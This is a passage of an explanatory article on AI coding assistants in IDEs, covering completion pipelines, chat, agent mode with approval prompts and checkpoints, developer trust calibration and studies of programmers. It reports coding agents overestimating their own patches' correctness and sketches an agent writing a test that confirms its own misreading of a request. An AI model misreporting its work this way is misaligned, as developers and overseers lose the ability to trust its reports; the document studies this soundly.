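# AI assistants in development environments: integration, usability and developers' trust in their output

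## How AI assistants are built into development environments

An integrated development environment (IDE) is a program for editing, running, testing and debugging code. Examples include Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and JetBrains' IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm. AI assistants now appear in IDEs in several forms. Inline completion suggests code at the cursor, usually in grey, as the developer types. A chat panel lets the developer ask questions and make requests in ordinary language. A coding agent carries out multi-step tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands.

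AI assistance entered development environments through code completion. Editors had long offered to finish a single name, and *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE* (2020) addressed how to fit a neural network into that feature. GitHub Copilot, from the Microsoft-owned code-hosting company GitHub, made longer suggestions common. GitHub (2023) dates its technical preview to June 2021 and its general release to June 2022. Chat came next, and a September 2023 presentation by Microsoft (2023) listed Copilot's chat as a public beta. GitHub (2024) announced editing across several files in October 2024, and in February 2025 it launched next-edit suggestions, which propose changes away from the cursor. By August 2025 VS Code had agents, and GitHub (2025) was adding checkpoints for undoing their work. In a spring 2026 changelog, GitHub (2026) introduced sessions in which the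 agent approves its own actions, and in the July changelog GitHub (2026) described a separate window, still in preview, for managing several agents at once.

### What the editor has to offer a model

A language model can use only what it learned in training and what the current request contains. In a browser chat window, the developer has to copy and paste information into the request. An IDE already holds most of the information needed for a helpful answer: the open files, cursor position, selected text, project structure, compiler errors, latest test output and version history. The assistant's software can attach any of these to the request automatically.

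Much of the machinery behind AI assistants in editors is older than the assistants. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), a paper on the security of AI editors, traces it to program analysis, in which the editor parses the code into a tree and works from that, with help from services that use the Language Server Protocol. The protocol is a common format that lets an editor request information from a separate program, the language server, such as where a function is defined, what type a value has, or which lines contain errors. This gives an AI assistant a source of facts about the code. For example, a language server can detect when a model has proposed a call to a function that does not exist.

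To see how the forms of assistance differ, suppose a developer wants the function `add_to_basket(product_id, quantity)` in a web shop's Python code to refuse any quantity that is not a positive whole number.

### An inline completion, step by step

When the developer types `if q` on the first line of the function's body, the Copilot extension in VS Code first tries to find a suggestion without sending a new request to a model. Microsoft's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), which announces the publication of the source code, describes the steps. If the new character matches the next one in a suggestion already on screen, the extension keeps showing the rest. Otherwise, it looks for a stored suggestion that fits. If it finds none, it checks whether the request from the previous keystroke is still running and, if so, reuses it instead of starting another.

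These savings matter because most calls to the model produce no code that the developer uses. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 31% of model calls in JetBrains' cloud completion end in a displayed suggestion and that developers accept 31% of those, or roughly one call in ten. Some calls are wasted because the developer has typed something else by the time the answer arrives, which happens often. JetBrains has therefore tried putting a small classifier in front of the model to predict, from about 120 signals including typing speed, whether it is a good moment for a completion. In a live test with some 3,500 Kotlin users, the classifier reduced the number of generated completions per user by 13.8%.

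If a new call to the model seems worthwhile, the extension gathers context. The first version of Copilot used only the file the developer was editing. In 2023, the models fast enough for code completion could take in about 6,000 characters, according to GitHub, so the engineers had to choose what to include. They began comparing the code around the cursor with the other open tabs and adding similar passages to the prompt, which raised acceptance of suggestions by 5% in relative terms. A very low similarity threshold worked best, because including even a poor match was better than including none.

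Open tabs still affect code completion in late 2026. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* lists the current file and other open files as the context for completion, and advises keeping related files open. If the project defines its own `ValidationError` in another file, the suggestion for the basket function may well use it when that file is open, but is more likely to use Python's generic `ValueError` when the file is closed.

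The extension then assembles the prompt from the code before the cursor (the prefix), the code after it (the suffix) and any snippets it found. A language model needs special training to use the suffix, because it ordinarily continues a text from left to right. In *Mellum*, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) describe how JetBrains trained the model of that name to do this. JetBrains cut half of the training files into a prefix P, a middle M and a suffix S, and rearranged the pieces in the order S, P, M. The model still writes from left to right, but both ends now come before the middle, so it learns to estimate p(M | S, P) rather than p(M | P). In a second round of training, JetBrains cut the files along the structure of the code, taking out whole function or loop bodies of up to 700 characters, because people rarely fill in random chunks of a file. When GitHub introduced the same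 technique, known as fill-in-the-middle, developers accepted 10% more of the completions they were shown.

In the basket function, the suffix contains the line that puts the item in the basket. If the prompt omits the suffix, the model may write that line a second time. General chat models tend to handle this task badly, even when they are good at others. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that they insert code at the wrong position, repeat the prefix or overwrite the suffix. Pavlichenko and colleagues add that chat models cost more and respond more slowly. Vendors therefore train small models specifically for this task. Mellum has 4 billion parameters. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes the engine that JetBrains ships for offline use, which has 100 million parameters and takes up little more than 100 megabytes.

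Completion is also harder when the cursor is in the middle of a word. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and in the JetBrains engine the whole phrase `for i in range(` is a single token. A developer who has typed only `for i` has split it, leaving fragments that seldom appeared in that form in the model's training data. Semenkin and colleagues solve this by backing up to the start of the token, generating from there and discarding every candidate that does not begin with what the developer typed. GitHub's engineers give an example of a model getting this wrong, in which a completion produced `dataet` where the code needed `dataset`.

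All of this has to happen between keystrokes. JetBrains aimed to serve 90% of Mellum's requests within 500 milliseconds. Copilot's average response time in November 2024 was under 200 milliseconds, according to QCon SF's *Speaker* page for David Cheney, who led the team running the service that handles the requests. On a fast laptop, the offline engine needed about 50 milliseconds. *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE* noted before Copilot existed that such a time limit restricts the size of the model, the processing before and after the call, and the number of candidates the model can produce.

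Semenkin and colleagues pass the model's output through three filters before showing it to the developer. The first removes dangerous commands (such as deleting a database), secrets such as access keys, and profanity. The second drops candidates to which the model gave a low score. The third runs the IDE's own inspections and discards code that refers to unknown names, mixes incompatible types or passes the wrong number of arguments. This filter is slow, so it runs last and has a time limit. If it doesn't finish in time, the suggestion does not appear. This step lost 1% of the valuable suggestions, which seems like a worthwhile trade-off. Finally, the system closes any bracket or quotation mark left open.

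The IDE's knowledge of the code is most useful for catching the model's errors at this stage, but it guarantees only that the code is valid. For example, `if quantity < 0: raise ValueError` passes all of these checks but is wrong if a quantity of zero should also be rejected.

The suggestion that remains after filtering appears as grey text. Tab accepts it and Escape dismisses it. The developer can also accept only the next word or line, or keep typing. Small details affect how pleasant this is to use. The JetBrains engine keeps the grey text from flickering as the developer types the suggested characters. It also waits a moment before displaying a suggestion, so that a developer who presses Tab to indent a line does not accept one that has just appeared.

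With completion, the developer specifies almost nothing beyond a location and a few characters or a comment, and has only two or three lines to read, but must do all the checking. If the code checks a quantity, for example, the developer has to work out whether the condition excludes zero, what happens if the quantity arrives from a web form as the text "3" (in Python, comparing that with a number causes a different kind of error), and how the code handles `True`, which Python counts as an integer. Microsoft's documentation tells users to run the relevant tests before relying on a suggestion in project code.

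### Next-edit suggestions

Ordinary completion inserts text at the cursor. This suits new code, as GitHub Next's *Copilot Next Edit Suggestions* points out, but helps much less with existing code, where one change requires others elsewhere. For example, if a developer changes `add_to_basket` to raise an error, the code that calls it has to handle that error. The developer could ask a chat panel to make the second change, but would have to stop and describe an edit already under way. In *Next Edit Prediction*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) give this interruption as their reason for wanting another mechanism.

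A next-edit system uses the developer's recent edits to predict where the next one belongs and what it should be. In VS Code, an arrow in the margin points to the place. Pressing Tab once moves the cursor there, and pressing it again accepts the change. Because the change may delete or replace code, grey text is no longer enough to display it. When Visual Studio gained the feature in June 2025, it showed the old code in red and the new code in green (Microsoft, 2025).

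*NES* (Chen, Xie et al., 2025) describes a system at the Chinese company Ant Group that uses one model to find where an edit belongs and another to write it, and responds in under 250 milliseconds. The system found the right location 75.6% of the time and reproduced the expected edit exactly in 27.7% of cases. Exact match is a strict measure because two different lines can do the same job. Among the company's 20,000 users, the effective acceptance rate for edits was 43%.

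GitHub first trained such a model on pull requests, the packages of finished changes that developers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code and often made no suggestion. A pull request records the final changes but not the order of the steps, the abandoned attempts or the moments when it was best to leave the code alone. So GitHub recorded volunteers' editing sessions and trained on those instead. Later it added reinforcement learning, in which a second model grades each suggested edit for correctness and for how easy the resulting diff (the display of added and removed lines) is to read. Users had complained of too many suggestions. In live tests, the November 2025 version showed 24.5% fewer than its predecessor, and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%.

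### Chat panels and inline edits

By the end of 2023, Copilot and its competitors offered chat as well as code completion (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024, *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*). Sergeyuk, Zakharov and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments*, reviewed 89 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that these two forms dominated and that about 53% of the studies concerned Copilot. Much of the evidence on how developers use assistants is therefore about one product, which has since changed form.

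In the chat panel, the developer types a request such as "Make `add_to_basket` reject any quantity that isn't a positive whole number." The software adds other material to this request. Microsoft's *Understand context in AI agents* lists the software maker's instructions to the model, the project's custom instructions, the conversation so far, material from the editor such as the active file or selection, anything the developer attached by name, and the results of any tools. Developers attach a file, folder or symbol by typing `#` and choosing it.

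A file on the screen is often included in the prompt, but not always. This depends on the interface and the settings, and VS Code leaves editor context out by default in its separate window for agents. Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code* advises attaching important files explicitly. A poor answer about a function may be due to a weak model or to a prompt that lacked the file, and developers can't always tell which from the answer alone.

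Inline chat is a compact alternative to the full chat panel. The developer selects a function, presses Ctrl+I and types a request in a small box in the editor. The result appears in place as a diff, with Keep and Undo buttons. Microsoft's *Inline chat* recommends the inline box for quick, targeted edits and the full panel for changes to several files. In the 2024 version of multi-file editing, developers picked the files themselves by adding them to a "working set" before writing the prompt.

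Chat requires more work up front than completion does. The developer has to put the rule into words, which at least forces a decision about how to handle zero, and has to make sure the request includes the right files. They also have more to read, often including an explanation. The developer still runs the tests, and has to notice on their own that two other functions accept quantities without any check.

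### Agent mode

An agent consists of a language model, tools and a program that calls the model repeatedly. VS Code calls this program a harness. The harness sends the model the request and some context, and the model returns an action, such as searching the project, reading a file, replacing lines or running a command. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. Microsoft's *Understand AI agents* stresses that the output of each action informs the next, so the model can use the result of a failed test in its next attempt.

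Microsoft illustrates the loop with nearly the same task as the one followed here, adding validation to a form. The agent finds the form, reads the related code and tests, and identifies how the project already validates input. It edits the form, adds tests and runs them. If something fails, it diagnoses the failure, makes another change and tests again. For larger jobs, a separate planning agent with read-only tools can first draft a proposal for the developer to approve.

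Since the developer no longer picks the files, the agent has to find them, and a project index helps. The software turns each snippet of code into a list of numbers called an embedding. Snippets with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the software can search for those closest to a query. A query about checking quantities can turn up a function called `ensure_positive` although the two share no words. GitHub described this as an experiment in 2023. VS Code now builds and maintains this kind of index automatically, and when the index isn't ready, the agent uses ordinary text search and language analysis instead.

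Rule files, which VS Code calls custom instructions, hold guidance that the developer would otherwise repeat in every conversation, such as the command that runs the tests or a convention that all validation errors use the project's own class. They matter more in longer sessions because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, VS Code replaces the older parts with a summary, which may drop a detail the developer mentioned earlier but leaves the instructions in a rule file unchanged.

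The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format through which an agent can use outside services such as an issue tracker or a database. Its role for services is roughly that of the Language Server Protocol for languages. A service's contents enter the prompt when the agent calls a tool and gets a result, not when the service is connected. Connecting a service also gives the agent more ways to affect the world. That may be why Visual Studio, according to Microsoft's documentation, leaves the tools from a newly added MCP server switched off until the developer selects them. In July 2026 GitHub (2026) made browser tools generally available, so an agent can open the shop's page and test the basket.

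Developers can restrain an agent through approval prompts, which request permission before the agent runs a command or takes some other action. Settings determine how often these prompts appear. In VS Code's default mode, the agent asks for approval wherever the configuration requires it. According to Microsoft, "Bypass Approvals" lets every tool call through, but the agent still stops to ask questions that only the developer can answer. With Autopilot, which GitHub introduced as a preview in its spring 2026 releases, the agent approves its own actions, retries after errors and works until the task is complete. Developers can also set rules for particular files, such as allowing edits in general but requiring that they review a diff and accept or reject the change for any file named `.env`, where projects commonly keep their passwords.

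Developers can use checkpoints to recover from mistakes that get past the prompts. VS Code takes a snapshot of the affected files before it processes each request, and restoring one returns both the files and the conversation to that point. Kiro, an IDE from Amazon Web Services, works the same way, according to its *Checkpoints* documentation. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* states that restoring a checkpoint does not reverse completed terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to external services. For example, if the agent tested its new validation by inserting rows into a shared test database, those rows remain after the restore.

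The list of edits awaiting review has a similar gap. It includes changes the agent made with its editing tools, but not files it altered by running a script. Claude Code, the terminal agent from the AI company Anthropic, likewise can rewind its own direct edits but not changes made by shell commands, and usually not those made by the subordinate agents it starts. Developers can check the project's version control to be sure of seeing every change.

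For the basket function, the developer may type a single sentence and get back a diff over four files, perhaps after approving a dozen commands. This form of assistant takes the least effort to instruct, which makes it easy to leave something out. The agent might take a quantity of zero to mean "remove the item", write the function accordingly and add a test confirming that zero removes the item. The test would pass because it checks the agent's code against the agent's own reading of the request. Only someone who knows what the shop intended could see that the reading was wrong.

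### Extension, AI-native editor, terminal

Developers can use an AI assistant as an extension to an existing editor, as part of an editor designed around the assistant, or as a terminal program that connects to the editor.

Copilot began as an editor extension. For some years it was split into two, one for inline suggestions in grey text and one for chat and next edits, and Microsoft began merging them in late 2025. An extension lets developers keep the editor they know, but it can do only what the editor allows. Semenkin and colleagues found that completion plugins for JetBrains IDEs had no common interface for grey text, so each built its own and they interfered with one another. JetBrains responded by building an interface into the platform, and by autumn 2024 Salesforce, Meta and GitLab were using it. If one provider has no suggestion at a given position, the platform tries the next.

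An AI-native IDE such as Cursor or Kiro avoids that dependence because one company controls the editor, the prompts and often a model too. Pavlichenko and colleagues point out that Cursor has its own specialised completion model, Tab. Its checkpoints, however, work much like those in other tools. Cursor's documentation describes them as local snapshots, separate from version control, that track the agent's changes but not the developer's. VS Code has also moved closer to being an AI-native IDE. Microsoft now describes it as an "open source AI editor" and has said it will move some AI components from the extension into the core. The distinction between an editor with AI added and an editor built for AI was probably clearer in 2024 than it is now.

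Copilot CLI (command-line interface) is an agent that runs as text in a terminal. On its own, it has no access to the developer's selection or the editor's error markers. According to GitHub's documentation, it receives both once connected to VS Code, so a developer can highlight a function and type only "Debug this". Proposed edits open in the editor as a diff with buttons to accept or reject them. If the developer has allowed edits without approval, however, the agent changes the file directly and carries on without showing the diff in which the developer would have read the code.

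The same agent is now often available in several of these places. The French company Mistral's *Agents* page describes a VS Code extension that uses the same agent system as the company's terminal tool and adds a chat mode. Microsoft's *Build with AI in VS Code* explains that VS Code can run a Copilot, Claude or OpenAI Codex harness. The choice affects how developers review changes as well as the quality of the code. With the Copilot harness in the ordinary editor window, a developer can keep or undo each change separately. With Claude or Codex in that window, the developer compares diffs of changes already saved, and can reject a change by asking the agent to revise it, editing the file by hand or discarding the change through version control.

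## What trust means, and when a suggestion is worth checking

A developer who gets a completion or a diff has to decide how closely to read it and whether to use it. Psychologists and engineers studied this kind of decision among pilots, ships' crews and factory operators long before code assistants existed. Research on coding tools has borrowed much of its vocabulary from that work.

### Trust and reliance

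Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of using the machine, and it depends not only on trust but also on workload, self-confidence, perceived risk, time pressure and the effort of engaging the machine. A developer who distrusts an assistant may still accept its code because a release is due, and one who trusts it may still write a function by hand because describing it would take longer.

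*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) objects to treating acceptance of generated code as a sign of trust, which is tempting because software records behaviour much more easily than attitudes. Even if acceptance did measure trust, high acceptance would not show that the trust was appropriate.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See also describe two other properties of trust that suit code assistants well. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, such as a tool that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A developer with specific trust might accept a loop over a list at a glance but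 read anything involving time zones line by line, and would reconsider that trust when the vendor changed the model.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) give the matching terms for behaviour, calling over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect or underuse of it "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

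For code, over-reliance means using output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) applies both terms to reviewing AI-written pull requests, where a reviewer can approve plausible code without enough scrutiny or reject a useful change despite sufficient evidence for it. Calibrated trust doesn't prevent every such error, because a developer who correctly believes that a tool is right nine times in ten will still sometimes accept a wrong suggestion.

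### Why people watch a reliable machine less closely

People who supervise a usually reliable machine tend to miss its failures, a tendency known as automation complacency. Lee and See describe experiments in which participants who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks often failed to notice when it went wrong. In another study, participants whose only task was monitoring detected almost all failures. To test whether inexperience or unrealistically frequent failures explained the misses, researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, and got the same results.

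One explanation is that people who trust a machine check it less, so they notice fewer of its faults and trust it more. Programming seems prone to this feedback loop because the consequences of a bad suggestion often appear late. If a developer accepts `if quantity < 0` and a customer orders zero items three weeks later, the developer may never connect the bug report with the suggestion.

The other, more charitable explanation is that checking takes time, so when failures are rare it can make sense to check less often and accept missing some. Both explanations probably hold some of the time. But in one flight simulation, ten minutes of manual control substantially improved participants' later detection of failures, which is hard to explain if they had already been judging correctly how often to check.

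Trust can also fall too far. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. According to Lee and See, trust in a machine tends to depend on its worst behaviour, and a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one, because people can learn to work around a constant fault. An assistant that always gets a project's date format wrong may therefore be easier to tolerate than one that occasionally invents a function. People who stop using an assistant don't see it improve, so their trust may stay low.

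### How an interface can change reliance

Usability is whether particular people can do a particular job with a tool, how much time and effort it takes them, and how satisfied they are with the tool. For a code assistant, the job includes checking and undoing changes as well as generating them. Suppose the same model produces the same change to four files in two editors, one of which displays a diff while the other writes straight to disk. The code is equally correct in both, but the developer with the diff can find the changed lines faster and is more likely to read them.

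Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the general idea with mazes. Across five studies, 731 people identified which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right exactly 80% of the time in the main design. They defined over-reliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong answers that a participant accepted. The researchers varied the maze's size and whether the AI only named an exit or also highlighted its path.

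Without the highlighted path, people over-relied on the AI more in medium mazes than in easy ones, although it was no less accurate there. The highlighted path made no notable difference in easy or medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in the hard ones, where tracing the route unaided took the most effort. Later studies in the series found a larger reduction when the explanation was easier to follow, and less over-reliance when a correct answer earned more money. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with the task against the ease of going along with the AI.

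This is good evidence that presentation can change reliance while accuracy stays the same. It applies only partly to programming, because the explanations in the mazes made errors unusually easy to see. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could see the error. A model's explanation of its code has no equivalent sign of error. It can describe a mistaken condition fluently, and reading it may make a developer more confident without making them better informed.

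### The choice as a sum

Simple arithmetic can show when using a suggestion is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the suggestion is correct, *S* the seconds that a correct one saves before checking, and *V* the seconds spent checking. If the suggestion is wrong, the developer may catch the error and spend *R* seconds repairing it, or miss it and pay a later cost *D*. Let *m* be the share of errors the developer misses. Using the suggestion pays, on average, if this quantity is positive:

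*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)[(1 − *m*)*R* + *mD*]

With the hypothetical values *S* = 60, *V* = 15, *R* = 40, *D* = 600, *p* = 0.7 and *m* = 0.1, correct suggestions save 42 seconds when averaged over all suggestions. Checking takes 15 seconds, which leaves 27. Each wrong suggestion loses developers an average of 96 seconds, with 36 from the nine errors in ten that they catch and 60 from the one they miss. Since three suggestions in ten are wrong, errors take away an average of 28.8 seconds per suggestion, and developers end up 1.8 seconds worse off per suggestion than without the tool.

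| Case | *p* | *V* | *m* | Average gain in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 15 | 0.1 | −1.8 |
| Checking takes half as long | 0.7 | 7.5 | 0.1 | +5.7 |
| The model is more often right | 0.8 | 15 | 0.1 | +13.8 |
| The model is more often right, but the developer is careless | 0.8 | 15 | 0.4 | −19.8 |

Faster checking turns the loss into a gain with the same model. A better model helps more in this example, but only while the developer remains careful. At *p* = 0.8, the gain disappears once the developer misses more than about 22% of errors. Even if carelessness saved all 15 seconds of checking time, the last case would still lose 4.8 seconds, so complacency can make a more accurate tool worse to use.

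Checking a suggestion saves time compared with accepting it unread if *V* is less than (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)(*D* − *R*). With the same starting numbers, this comes to 151 seconds, so a 15-second check is well worth doing. The saving shrinks as the model improves. Once more than about 97% of suggestions are correct, the check takes more time than it saves, and skipping it would be reasonable. If a missed error takes up ten times as much time, however, the threshold rises to about 99.7%, so skipping checks that are unnecessary for a throwaway script can be reckless for code that handles payments.

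Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a similar comparison, but of costs and benefits as the person perceives them. This difference matters in a company because the developer feels *V* immediately, while *D* may fall months later on a colleague, a customer or whoever is on call that night. Skipping the check may therefore be sensible given what the developer personally bears, even though the organisation loses overall. The sum counts the seconds regardless of who spends them, and it cannot be used to decide who is responsible for the failure.

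The sum also leaves out interruptions and learning. Reading an unrequested suggestion can break a train of thought, and getting back to work may take longer than the reading did. Checking can teach a developer about an unfamiliar library, while accepting code unread may save time now but leave them less able to catch errors later. The sum also treats each suggestion as right or wrong, when many are useful after a small edit. It assumes that handwritten code has no bugs, which makes suggestions look worse by comparison. And *V* and *m* are not independent, because the easiest way to cut checking time is to read less carefully, so an interface helps only if it makes checking faster without letting more errors through.

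### Whether a model's confidence is a useful guide

The *p* in the sum is an average over many suggestions, but a developer has to judge one at a time. If the assistant could attach a dependable probability to each, the developer could concentrate on the doubtful ones. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy in which developers review high-confidence code lightly, read medium-confidence code with care, and reject low-confidence code or change the prompt.

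The policy depends on the model being calibrated, which here describes the model's confidence, not the developer's trust. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A code model is calibrated if P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every value of *p*. Researchers can obtain the confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens or by asking the model to rate its own answer.

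Spiess and colleagues found that the models of the time were poorly calibrated. Among thousands of line completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests. With the illustrative times used earlier, a developer who believed such a suggestion was 90% likely to be correct would expect to save about 29 seconds but would actually lose about 30 on average.

Rescaling can correct this kind of exaggeration. If suggestions with 90% confidence are right about half the time, the tool can use past results to display 50% instead. But accurate percentages may still be of little use. A model that solves 72% of a set of problems could report 72% confidence on every one. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate, would be close to zero, but a developer couldn't use the figure to decide which solutions to check. Spiess and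 colleagues therefore also report a skill score, which measures improvement over this constant guess and is 1 for perfect predictions. They raised GPT-3.5's score on code completion from 0 to 0.15 by including examples of earlier completions in the prompt.

Newer work suggests that telling good code from bad is harder than making confidence percentages accurate. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested 17 uncertainty measures based on the generated code and six taken before generation. They scored each by how often it ranks a failing program as riskier than a passing one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each combination of model and benchmark, the best measure based on the generated code scored between about 0.60 and 0.70, and no measure was consistently the best. Rescaling made the confidence percentages more accurate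 but added little beyond knowing the model's overall pass rate.

An example from the same paper shows why. Two programs were supposed to compare every pair of elements in a list. One did, but the other compared only neighbouring elements and failed. The model had similar confidence in both. Token probabilities reflect how likely the text is, and a common mistake can be very likely text. The paper's experiments used open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't establish how much information larger models could provide. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) compared five methods and likewise found that those needing only a single pass through the model correlated weakly with correctness, and that small models' own statements of confidence were unreliable.

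Larger models can also be overconfident about the code they write. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult repository tasks to coding agents running on three leading models of the time. A second agent, running on the same model, then inspected each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the agent succeeded on only 35% of the tasks. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

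Instructing the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence. Across the models, the share of failing patches rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, so they were no better at distinguishing the two. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches, although 100 tasks were too few to be sure of the difference. Agents that saw only the task and the repository tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than agents that reviewed the finished patch, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch may distract the reviewing agent from the difficulty of the task. It could well distract a human reviewer in the same way.

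A single confidence estimate for a whole patch doesn't show the developer which part is doubtful. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) explores separate estimates for different parts of the output, which an editor could use to highlight doubtful code. The meaning of an estimate also depends on how "correct" is defined, since code can pass all its tests and still have a security flaw. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that most earlier work compares confidence with performance on general tasks or with whether code functions, not with whether it is secure.

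### What the common measures capture

Studies of code assistants usually measure how often developers accept suggestions, how much of the accepted code survives, how developers answer surveys, or how well they detect errors. Often, little can be inferred about one of these measures from results on another.

The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept. Suppose Ana and Ben each see 100 suggestions, of which 70 are correct, and each accepts 70 of the 100. Ana reads them and accepts 63 correct suggestions and seven wrong ones. Ben accepts his without reading them and ends up with 49 correct suggestions and 21 wrong ones. Their acceptance rates are identical, but Ana has accepted 23% of the wrong suggestions and Ben 70%.

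The acceptance rate also depends on which suggestions the vendor chooses to display. De Moor and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on when to offer completions, cite a finding that optimising for acceptance leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions. They add that a rejected suggestion can still help, for example if it reminds a developer of a function's name but gets the arguments wrong. A developer may also accept a suggestion they know is wrong because correcting it is quicker than typing the code themselves.

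Survival, also called persistence, is how much of the accepted code remains after some interval. It reveals when a developer accepts a suggestion and deletes it a minute later. But a bug that nobody notices survives too, and a correct line may disappear when someone reorganises the file. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of GitHub Copilot, found to its authors' surprise that acceptance rate correlated better than survival did with how productive users said they were. That supports acceptance as an indicator of perceived productivity, but it does not show that the accepted code was correct.

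Surveys are the most direct way to study trust as an attitude, and researchers can use them to learn reasons that telemetry doesn't show, though the answers depend on how the questions are worded. They are weaker evidence of how well people check. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of scientists who program, respondents' confidence in their ability to evaluate AI-written code was unrelated to the number of checking methods they reported (correlation 0.05). It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). Lee and See describe an even odder mismatch from automation research, in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of failures, while the others caught 18.7%.

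Error detection comes closest to measuring *m*. Researchers give people output that contains known errors and count how many they catch. They also need to count how much correct output people reject, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. The results also depend on how often errors occur. In the first maze study, participants who worked on the easy and medium mazes saw six wrong answers in 30, after a training round in which they were told when they and the AI were wrong. A developer whose assistant is wrong once in a hundred suggestions gets far fewer reminders to check.

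## Programmers observed while they work with assistants

Telemetry records that a developer pressed Tab, but not whether they read the code first. Researchers have to watch people work to find that out. Most ask participants to think aloud while solving a programming task, record the screen and interview them afterwards. Some also track participants' eyes, or have participants label their own recordings.

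### Acceleration and exploration

For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from universities, use Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes each. The participants worked in Python, Rust, Haskell or Java on one of four tasks, such as writing part of a chat application or generating and plotting number sequences. The researchers used grounded theory, a method that starts without a hypothesis. They tagged whatever seemed relevant in the recordings, looked for patterns, and designed new tasks to test them.

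"Grounded Copilot" concludes that people use Copilot in two modes. In acceleration, the programmer knows the next step and uses Copilot to get there faster. In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses it to find an approach, a library function or syntax. Participants moved back and forth between the two. Breaking the problem into small pieces they understood was the main trigger for acceleration. Knowing the language well mattered less, and one participant who was uncomfortable in Python still accelerated because they knew the algorithm.

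Participants checked suggestions differently in the two modes. During acceleration, they quickly scanned a suggestion for features they expected, such as a function name or a loop. They accepted it if it matched the code they already had in mind, and otherwise usually kept typing. During exploration, they read suggestions line by line, looked up documentation and ran the code. They were also more willing to accept an imperfect suggestion and fix it. One participant accepted a 40-line block because it was close enough to edit.

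In total, participants spent 248.6 minutes interacting with Copilot in exploration and 104.7 minutes in acceleration. This ratio depends heavily on the tasks, because the researchers deliberately included unfamiliar libraries.

The quick glance works well for catching suggestions that go in the wrong direction, but probably less well for catching subtle errors. A programmer who expects the basket function to check the quantity and raise an error would see both in `if quantity < 0: raise ValueError`, and might miss that it still lets zero through.

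Programmers who use an assistant to explore read its suggestions carefully but may not know what to look for. At the time of the study, Copilot could show up to ten alternatives in a separate pane, and some participants took repetition among them as a sign that the model was confident. One accepted a call to an unfamiliar networking library because the same call kept appearing. Repetition, like token probability, is a risky guide to whether code is correct.

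Programmers struggled to find errors in code they had accepted. In one session, Copilot's code opened a file in read-only mode, so the program failed when writing to it. The participant spent a long time adding unrelated code and never finished the task. Another participant said they would rather make a mistake themselves, because they would at least understand it.

Long suggestions caused trouble mainly during acceleration. One participant dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds with "Oh God, no", but others felt compelled to read such suggestions and lost track of the line they had been about to type. Of the nine participants who had used Copilot before, three had already switched it off, all citing distraction as one reason.

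Barke and colleagues also analysed five livestreams by programmers using Copilot outside the study, and saw the same two modes. The livestreams are a useful check, but one researcher tagged them using categories that were already fixed, and the livestreamers, like the study's participants, were being watched.

### Twelve activities and the time they take

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) wanted to measure how long programmers spend on each kind of activity while using Copilot. They recorded 21 people from a large organisation, each doing one of eight tasks, such as training a machine-learning model or writing tests. The tasks took about 12 minutes on average.

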